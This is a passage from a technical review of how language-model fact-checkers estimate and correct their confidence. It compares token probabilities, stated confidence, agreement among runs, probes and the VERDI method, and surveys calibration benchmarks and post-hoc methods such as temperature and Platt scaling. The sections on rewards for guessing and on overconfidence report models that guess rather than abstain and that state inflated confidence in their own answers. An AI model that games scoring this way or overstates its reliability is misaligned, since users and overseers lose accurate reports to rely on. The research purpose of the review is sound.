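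Both methods require one more short call and still need token probabilities, so the collapse described above affects them too. In Müller and colleagues' tests on science and mathematics questions, many models gave P(True) scores near 1.0 and few intermediate ones, and the scores had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right.

Stated confidence needs no special access to the model, because the model writes the number as ordinary text. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows the model the question and its full response, then prompts it to rate its confidence that the answer is correct from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. Other systems have the model give the number along with its verdict, which saves a second call to the model. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* also uses a version in which the model reasons step by step before giving the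 number.

Müller and colleagues found that models used only a few different scores, most of them high, and that the scores of instruction-tuned models didn't track accuracy. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

A developer who can see token probabilities can get a finer number out of the same question. In one variant that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested, the model states its confidence as a single digit d from 0 to 9, where 9 stands for the range 0.90 to 1.00. The software then averages over all the digits the model might have written:

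c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.1, then c = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.90. The method can therefore give different scores to two verdicts with the same written digit if their digit probabilities differ, whereas plain stated confidence would score them equally.

### Agreement among repeated answers

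The developer can also run the same check several times and use the share of runs that return a verdict as the confidence in that verdict. If 16 of 20 runs return "false", the confidence in "false" is 0.80. This share estimates the overall probability of reaching the verdict (the left side of the equation above), which the token probability of a single run does not measure. This method works through any interface that returns text, but 20 runs cost about 20 times as much as one, including the searches if the system repeats them.

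Confidence scores based on a small number of runs are imprecise. With ten runs, the only possible score above 0.95 is 1.0, which requires all ten to agree. A verdict that the model reaches 90% of the time will still be unanimous in about 35% of ten-run tests (0.9^10), so a newsroom with a threshold of 0.95 would publish about a third of such verdicts without review.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's random draws vary. Sarfati and colleagues had a forecasting model answer 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from the lowest setting to about 1.6, the average share of runs giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. Agreement went from far above accuracy to below it, so a developer can't assume that 80% agreement means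 an 80% chance of being right without testing this at the temperature in use.

Müller and colleagues held the temperature fixed and had the models answer each question ten times. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged every option separately as correct or incorrect, which is close to giving a verdict on a claim. Of the four methods compared on these long answers, only agreement among the ten answers was well calibrated. The summary comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a system that overstated every confidence by 0.2. The calibration plots are better evidence, and they also show that agreement followed accuracy closely.

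On real claims the advantage is smaller or less certain. Wang, Khalid and colleagues compared several scores on three sets of claims. Their consistency score tests whether the model's judgments are consistent with one another under different assumptions, rather than taking a simple vote over repeated runs.

| Calibration error | Stated confidence | Token probability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
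| GPT-4o, SciFact | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, FeLMWk | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, HoVER | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SciFact | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FeLMWk | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HoVER | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Consistency had a lower error than token probability and stated confidence in all six rows, and those two were about equally bad. In four of the rows, consistency also beat Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency, the paper's own combination of signals. But an error of 0.17 is still far too high for a newsroom to take the scores at face value.

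A model that makes the same mistake on every run gets full agreement on a wrong verdict. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this was widespread on their multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. It may be more of a danger when fact-checking uses search, because every run might find the same misleading article. Qi and colleagues report that CoT-UQ, a method that uses agreement among five lines of reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.582 on FEVER, not much better than guessing.

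Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text, where two runs can agree in different words. *CLSGen* credits it to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect made-up answers. The software groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

Suppose six of ten runs give Lyon as someone's birthplace, in various phrasings, three give Paris and one gives Nice. The entropy over these three meanings is H = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. High entropy means low confidence, but entropy isn't a probability, so it needs converting to one before anyone can measure its calibration. Grouping answers by meaning is trivial when the verdict has fixed labels. If the only labels are "true" and "false", entropy ranks verdicts by confidence in the same order as the size of the majority,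 so it adds nothing to a count. It is more useful for checking facts that a model has written in its own words.

The names of these scores can mislead. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which audits how earlier comparisons defined their scores, records a "label probability" that was estimated from ten samples because token probabilities weren't available. Wang, Luo and colleagues use "self-consistency" for the average stated confidence among the runs that gave the most common answer, so the score would be high even if only a bare majority of runs agreed, as long as those runs were very confident.

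### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. The model itself doesn't change. A simple version averages the activations over all the tokens, giving a list x, and computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

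where training sets the weights w and the offset b using answers already marked right or wrong.

Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small open model trained to forecast news events from articles in its prompt. The probe they chose reads layer 21 of 36 and uses a summary of how the activations vary together, instead of their average. On 3,020 forecasts, its calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The probe was no better at picking out the wrong forecasts, as the two AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.758. The model's stated confidence was too high, since forecasts it stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time and those at 0.75 only 44%.

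The study tested forecasts. A probe that works for forecasting may not work for fact-checking, because a forecaster estimates what will happen while a fact-checker weighs existing evidence.

The comparison also favors the probe, because it was trained on labelled outcomes while the stated confidence was not corrected. The two had equal AUROCs, so fitting a correction to the stated confidence on the same labels might remove much of the gap. One of the paper's mathematics tests supports this. The model in that test had already been trained to state its confidence, and after a further correction its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe. The probe still ranked better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best other score.

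The same group found that ranking improved on forecasts as well with two larger general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash, AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.768 and calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054. For GLM-4.5-Air, AUROC rose from 0.691 to 0.783 and calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.102. The ranking gain for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer statistically clear once the researchers removed cases where the reasoning revealed the answer.

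A probe adds almost no computation to a verdict, but it needs training data. Training the GLM probes took 11,835 marked answers to 3,945 questions. A probe can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the first probe's calibration error was 0.140, three times its usual level, though the error for stated confidence was higher, at 0.178. The main obstacle is that only someone who can run a model's weights can read its activations, so outsiders can't probe models that a company offers only through a commercial interface.

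### VERDI: confidence from the written reasoning

Qi and colleagues, at the job site Indeed, designed VERDI for systems whose token probabilities are missing or uninformative. It scores the analysis that a checking model writes before its verdict and needs no further calls to that model. The prompt makes the model work in steps: list the claims in a text, compare each with the source document, label each one as verified, fabricated or not found, and then give an overall verdict. VERDI takes three signals from this analysis:

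- **Step-verdict alignment** is the share of steps with a conclusion that point the same way as the final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin** is the share of the individual claims on the majority side. It is near 1 if almost all of them went the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly.
- **Evidence grounding** is the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, with longer quotes counting for more. Invented quotes lower it.

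The method also uses four simpler counts: the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words (such as "however"), negations and quotations in it. A logistic regression combines all seven inputs into a confidence score. Like the simple probe above, which uses the same formula, it learns its weights from verdicts that people have already marked.

Alignment is based on the idea that a wrong verdict often contradicts the steps that led to it. In one of Indeed's own checks, average alignment was 0.925 for right verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones. But low alignment doesn't always mean the verdict is wrong. In the paper's worked example, a text makes three claims about a job candidate. The model verifies two, finds the third fabricated and rejects the text, as its instructions require when any claim is fabricated. Only one of the three steps supports rejection, so alignment should be 1/3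 (the paper puts it at 2/3), even though the verdict follows from the steps. A fact-checker that rejects a long statement for one false detail would have the same problem.

The public tests used GPT-4.1-mini on 500 claims from FEVER and 500 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Each claim came with the right evidence passages, so the model only had to decide whether they supported it.

| AUROC | VERDI | Token probability |
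|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.737 | 0.523 |
| SciFact | 0.910 | 0.511 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.717 | 0.371 |

On the claim datasets, VERDI ranked verdicts clearly better than token probability, which barely beat chance. VERDI's AUROC was lower with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.662 on FEVER and 0.798 on SciFact. With three open Qwen3.5 models on FEVER, it ranged from 0.560 to 0.699, and the margin of error for the two larger models included chance. None of these tests involved a search or a "not enough evidence" label, so they leave out two common ways a fact-check can go wrong.

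It is less clear that the three main signals explain the method's performance. On FEVER, the number of negations alone gave an AUROC of 0.718, almost as good as the full method, while alignment alone gave 0.529. Analyses that refute a claim naturally contain more words like "not" and "no", so the count may partly show which verdict the model gave. If most of the mistakes were on one verdict, knowing the verdict would be enough to separate many right answers from wrong ones. That pattern might not hold for other claims, and Qi and colleagues found that the simple counts transferred poorly between datasets.

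VERDI also misses errors that follow from consistent reasoning. Of the wrong verdicts on FEVER, 59% had an alignment of 0.8 or higher, usually because the model had misread the evidence. The written analysis also may not show what led to the verdict. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article from a forecaster's prompt, its stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning showed no change.

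The job site Indeed also tried VERDI for choosing which verdicts humans should review, with GPT-5.4-mini on its own hiring texts. It used the threshold that best balanced catching wrong verdicts against flagging correct ones.

| Check | Accuracy before review | Flagged | Errors caught | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the candidate | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
| Details of the job | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
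| Relevance of skills | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% |

With the newsroom costs from the first section (20 for a wrong publication, 1 for a review), reviewing only the flagged verdicts would cost about 95, 68 and 72 per 100 verdicts. Reviewing everything would cost 100, and publishing everything between 234 and 340. So the scores are useful, but in the first check they save only 5% compared with reviewing everything, because nearly one in twenty unflagged verdicts is still wrong. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of examples for choosing the threshold, so the savings on new texts could be smaller.

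Token probabilities had some value in Indeed's own data. With GPT-4.1-mini, they had an AUROC of 0.716 for claims about the candidate, compared with 0.825 for VERDI and 0.632 for stated confidence. For the simpler question of whether a text made any such claims, they beat VERDI by 0.912 to 0.806. Since token probabilities come with the model's output, they are worth testing on a sample of the actual task before replacing them.

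### Which commercial models return token probabilities

The newest commercial models mostly don't return token probabilities, at least when they reason. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they can't return token probabilities. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2. Even with reasoning off, the output format may prevent a model from returning them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that those two older models returned an empty list of logprobs whenever the answer had to follow a fixed JSON layout.

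Qi and colleagues found that no version of Anthropic's Claude returned token probabilities as of March 2026. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude but ignores requests for token probabilities (logprobs). The layer also returns only one answer per request, so measuring agreement among ten answers takes ten requests.

Google added logprobs to Gemini, then removed them from the 3.X models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that requests which had worked the day before now failed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in Gemini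 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

A developer who runs an open model's weights can read both its token probabilities and its activations. For the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models covered here, the practical choices are stated confidence, agreement among repeated runs, and a score taken from the written analysis. OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, so a developer measuring agreement can send the same request many times but can't control how much the answers vary.

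| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per verdict | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Logprobs | None | Close to 1 on almost every verdict, especially after reasoning |
| P(True) | Logprobs | One short call | Same collapse towards 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short call | A few high numbers, loosely tied to accuracy |
| Agreement among runs | Text only | One full run per sample | High when the model repeats the same mistake; depends on temperature |
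| Semantic entropy | Text only, plus a way to group answers by meaning | One full run per sample, plus grouping | Same as agreement, plus grouping errors; adds nothing for true/false labels |
| Probe | Model weights and labelled answers | Almost none | Less reliable on unfamiliar material |
| VERDI | A written analysis and labelled verdicts | No further model calls | Misses errors with consistent reasoning |

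## How well calibrated are language models before any correction?

Uncorrected confidence can be nearly accurate or far too high, depending on the model and on how hard the questions are. On questions about charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and got 97% right. On unsolved mathematics problems, a version of the same model estimated its chance of success at 62% on average but succeeded 10% of the time.

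### Checking whether citations are real

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve language models on a narrow fact-checking task, deciding whether a reference in a scientific paper is genuine. The models judged from memory, without searching. Of the 1,119 references in the main test set, 54% are invented or contain a false detail, such as the wrong authors. The accuracy figures below are calculated from that share and the first two columns.

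| Model | Fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 88% | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 88% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 15% | 72% | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 0.202 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 69% | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 63% | 0.316 |

The two Claude models were close to calibrated in September 2026. The others, tested in May, were not, and accuracy explains only part of the difference. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, but Gemini's calibration error was much larger. A checker with 69% accuracy that reported a confidence of 1.0 on every verdict would have a calibration error of 0.31, so Gemini's confidence was probably close to 1 on almost everything, including the half of the fakes that it missed.

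A checker can be well calibrated on this test and still not be ready to use, because fake references are much rarer in real submissions. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the references in real submissions are fake. Among 1,000 such references, Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of the 20 fakes and wrongly flag about 158 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right. On the test set, where most references are fake, 87% of its flags were right.

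Allowing GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference reduced its calibration error only from 0.190 to 0.175. It caught 97% of the fakes instead of 84%, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the real references instead of 41%. The model tended to call a reference fake as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database is missing many real papers. It also did much worse on papers published after its training data ends, wrongly flagging 76% of the real ones.

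### Easy questions, hard questions and unsolved problems

The chart result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), in which six models answered 102 questions about images of charts and tables. Five of the six got at least 94% right, and four of those five were slightly underconfident. Claude Fable 5, for example, got 97% right with an average confidence of 0.89. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was overconfident, getting 84% right with an average confidence of 0.98.

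Sánchez also tested six models on questions about a folder of financial documents. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% when the folder held only the relevant documents, and fell to between 68% and 81% when the rest were added. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence did not help identify the extra mistakes. The exact accuracies are less certain, because an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the grading software matched answers.

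The mathematics result comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on 87 open problems in geometry and found a calibration error of 0.513. Predicting whether one can prove a conjecture is very different from checking a claim, but the result shows how overconfident a recent model can be on unfamiliar and very difficult work.

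Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard based on 2,500 expert-written questions, covers far more models. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. The last column below shows roughly what each model's calibration error would have been if it had reported a confidence of 1.0 on every answer. The model names come from matching the leaderboard's accuracies with those in Texas A&M (2026) for GPT-4o and in AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam* for the next two models.

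| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Third most accurate, late 2026 | 46.4% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Second most accurate, late 2026 | 46.5% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Most accurate, late 2026 | 54.8% | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Calibration error has fallen a great deal since GPT-4o, but much of the fall comes from better accuracy. The most accurate model's error is only slightly lower than it would be if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer. The second and third most accurate models have almost the same accuracy, but one has an error of 0.20 and the other 0.51, so overconfidence on hard questions isn't inevitable. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* already listed two models with similar accuracies, 20.3% and 21.6%, but errors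 of 0.34 and 0.72.

The exam probably makes the older models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use, because its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong. The claims a newsroom checks aren't selected this way.

Some models are underconfident. In the 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and was somewhat underconfident in all four categories. It had the same Brier score as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.103). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. The questions were all in English; a later section covers a study of 47 languages.

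### Post-training

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the post-training of a base model, the raw text predictor. Post-training includes instruction tuning, which raised calibration error in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. The June 2026 study also separates the effect of the training from that of the chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant. It compares six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions, and these are the average calibration errors:

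| Source of confidence | Base model | After post-training | With chat format as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The study scores the model's confidence in all four options for each question, not only in the one it would choose. Since three of the four are wrong, a model that gave every option 100% would have an error of 0.75.

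Post-training causes most of the loss of calibration in token probabilities, and the chat format adds a little more. The size of the effect varies greatly between models. With both changes, the calibration error for the answer letter rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma model. The details of post-training therefore probably matter more than whether a model had any. Leng and colleagues (2025), whom the study cites, found that the reward models used in some post-training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. This may explain how post-training makes models less calibrated.

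But post-training can't be the only reason stated confidence is poorly calibrated. The base models already had an average error of 0.39 when they wrote out a percentage, although the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters were close to calibrated.

### Judging their own answers

The same study tested whether models are more confident in an answer because it appears to be their own. The researchers placed each answer option either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

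On average, the models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal ratings such as "very high". The calibration error also rose, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The effect on stated percentages ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. The effect was 11 points in GPT-5.2, and 8 points in the open models on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

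Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite result. The researchers suggest that the model treats having written an answer as a sign that the answer is right.

The experiment is an imperfect test of that idea. The researchers inserted the answers in the assistant's part, and the model wouldn't have chosen most of them. The wording also changed slightly, since the stated-percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Still, a developer can easily ask for the confidence in a separate request that presents the verdict as if the user had supplied it.

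The change should reduce overconfidence, but it may not help an editor find the mistakes. Lowering every confidence improves calibration when three options in four are wrong, and the researchers generally saw no clear difference in how the change affected correct and incorrect answers.

### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI blame hallucination on the way developers test models. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, they argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

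If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. If a wrong answer loses k points, the guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). Guessing is then better than abstaining only when p is above 50% for k = 1, or above 95% for k = 19, the same threshold as in the newsroom example. OpenAI proposes penalties of this kind.

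Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, uses k = 1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, and declined or partly answered the rest. The rate was only 4% for two Gemini 4 models, so a model can learn to hold back. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since the next lowest, 8%, belongs to the tiny LFM3-1.7B, which may simply decline most questions.

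Older results are worse. On the previous set of questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and had a net score of 43, which implies about 24% wrong. In an earlier snapshot of *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 got 57% right and about 37% wrong. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions doesn't explain Fable 5.2's improvement.

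A model can know more than others and still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on this test but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. Anthropic reports in a September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

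These results fit the argument about guessing, but they don't explain why stated confidence is too high. A model could answer every question and still report a confidence of 0.3 when it was guessing. A benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't score the stated confidence, so it doesn't reward inflating it.

### Numbers copied from people

Another explanation is that models copy the way people write about certainty. Xiong and colleagues suggested this in 2024, according to the June 2026 study. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be "learned rhetoric" that doesn't reflect the model's internal uncertainty.

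The base models' results are consistent with this explanation, since those models learned by predicting text and their written percentages were far less accurate than their token probabilities. But a base model may simply be bad at following an instruction to rate an answer, which would give the same pattern. Neither result compares the models' numbers with the ones people write, so there is less evidence for this explanation than for the effect of post-training. Even if the habit comes from human writing, models can avoid it, since Claude Opus 4.6's confidences are spread out and slightly low.

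### Two public tests of chatbots

Two tests from 2026 checked chatbots on the kind of questions the public asks. Neither measured calibration, which requires comparing numerical confidence with accuracy.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers changed over time in ways Full Fact judged clear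 failures.

These changes matter for anyone who uses agreement among repeated answers as a confidence score, because ten identical answers on Sunday may be weak evidence of what the model will answer on Monday. Kim and colleagues saw a similar change in their citation test, where Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May and 15% in September. A newsroom that measures calibration once therefore can't assume the result will last, even if the model's name stays the same.

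The other test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The US broadcaster NPR ran it with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories. The chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

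This is good evidence that chatbots can resist known propaganda, but weaker evidence about fact-checking in general, because the questions were built around false stories. A chatbot that rejected every claim would do well on these questions but would also reject accurate reports. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to rejecting everything in the citation test, where it caught 91% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 70% of the real references.

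### When errors become rare

As models become more accurate, overconfidence gets harder to see. Suppose a fact-checker reports 0.99 confidence in every verdict and is right 97% of the time. Its calibration error is only 0.02, lower than that of any model in the citation test, but it makes three times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. If publishing a wrong verdict about a drug dose is 100 times as bad as having to review one, publishing at 0.99 would be three times as bad on average as reviewing.

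An editor is unlikely to notice this from a few checks. If the fact-checker is right 97% of the time, there is about a 54% chance that 20 randomly chosen verdicts will all be right (0.97^20). If it were right only 80% of the time, that chance would be about 1%. Even 100 verdicts would contain only about three mistakes, compared with one if the 0.99 confidence were calibrated, and chance alone can easily produce that difference. The problem becomes clear after roughly 1,000 checks, with about 30 mistakes instead of 10.

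Having few wrong claims also makes measures of discrimination unreliable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* checked long answers and found only five claims that the evidence contradicted. Each of these determines a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one of them from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the score by 0.2.

The mistakes that remain may also be harder for a person to spot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 8% of the fake references in the citation test. It did worst on titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, and on real papers listed with another paper's authors.

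## How can scores be corrected after the model has answered?

If verdicts at 0.95 turn out to be right 80% of the time, the simplest repair is to report 0.80 instead. Post-hoc calibration does this systematically, with a function that turns each raw confidence into a corrected one and leaves the model and its verdicts alone. It needs only the scores, so it also works on models that a company offers through a commercial interface. The modern practice goes back to Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 compared several such functions on image and document classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

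1. Set aside claims that people have already checked, ideally a random sample of the kind the system will meet.
2. Run the fact-checker on them, and record each verdict's raw confidence and whether the verdict was right.
3. Fit a function from raw confidence to the chance of being right.
4. Freeze the function and measure calibration on fresh labelled claims.

The last step guards against fitting the function to noise in the first set of claims. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter function to half of a set of academic questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibration error fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on that half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the other half, so hardly any of the gain came from fitting noise.

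### Four standard methods

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of a confidence score c, ln(c / (1 − c)). A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds 0, and 0.95 has log-odds 2.94. Log-odds z convert back to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−z).

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

Dividing the log-odds of a raw 0.95 score by T = 2 lowers them from 2.94 to 1.47, which is a confidence of 0.81. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores away from it. The developer usually picks the T with the best log score on the labelled claims. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this search has no false optima. They trace the formula back to the statistician Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Sampling temperature uses the same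 formula, but here the developer applies it to finished scores, so the answers don't change.

If the fact-checker gives a probability to each of three labels, the developer raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 become 0.43, 0.19 and 0.38. The top label stays the same, so the verdict does not change.

**Platt scaling**, from 1999, adds a shift:

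corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

With slope a = 0.5 and intercept b = −0.5, a raw confidence of 0.95 goes from log-odds of 2.94 to 0.97, which is a confidence of 0.73. The slope alone, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2, would give 0.81, and the intercept lowers that to 0.73. The intercept can also move a score across 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do. Here, a raw 0.55 becomes 0.40.

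**Histogram binning** divides the scale into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy:

corrected confidence = right verdicts in the bin / all verdicts in the bin

**Isotonic regression** chooses its own bins. Among all functions f that never decrease, it finds the one that minimises

Σ (f(cᵢ) − zᵢ)²

where zᵢ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In effect, it merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. If 15 of 20 verdicts at 0.55 were right (75%) but only 21 of 30 at 0.75 (70%), all 50 would get the same corrected confidence, 36/50 or 0.72.

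For the 100 verdicts from the section on measurement, the best temperature is almost exactly 2, and the best Platt slope and intercept are about 0.40 and 0.26.

| Method | Raw 0.95 (80% right) | Raw 0.75 (70% right) | Raw 0.55 (55% right) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Temperature | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Platt | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
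| Histogram or isotonic | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 |

The zero in the last row appears only because these two methods copied each group's accuracy from the labelled set. With 20 verdicts in a group, that accuracy could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### From image classifiers to language models

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling beat the other methods on most of their image tasks. It reduced the calibration error of their overconfident 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013, while histogram binning reduced it to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050. They concluded that the miscalibration of such networks was simple enough to correct with one parameter.

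The confidence that language models state is often harder to correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all four methods on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. The datasets included PopQA and NQOpen, which contain factual questions, and MMLU, which tests academic knowledge.

| Calibration error | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
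| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.147 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.232 | 0.078 |

Platt scaling did well in every row. Temperature scaling removed only about half of the error on the factual questions, and histogram binning made calibration worse on MMLU. Temperature scaling was also generally ineffective in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), where the other three methods gave nearly the same results.

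Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves why correcting scores with a single temperature parameter can fail. If a model states more than 0.5 on every answer, its log-odds are all positive. Dividing them by a positive temperature keeps them positive, so every corrected confidence stays above 0.5. If the model is right less than half the time, its calibration error can't fall below 0.5 minus its accuracy, whatever the temperature.

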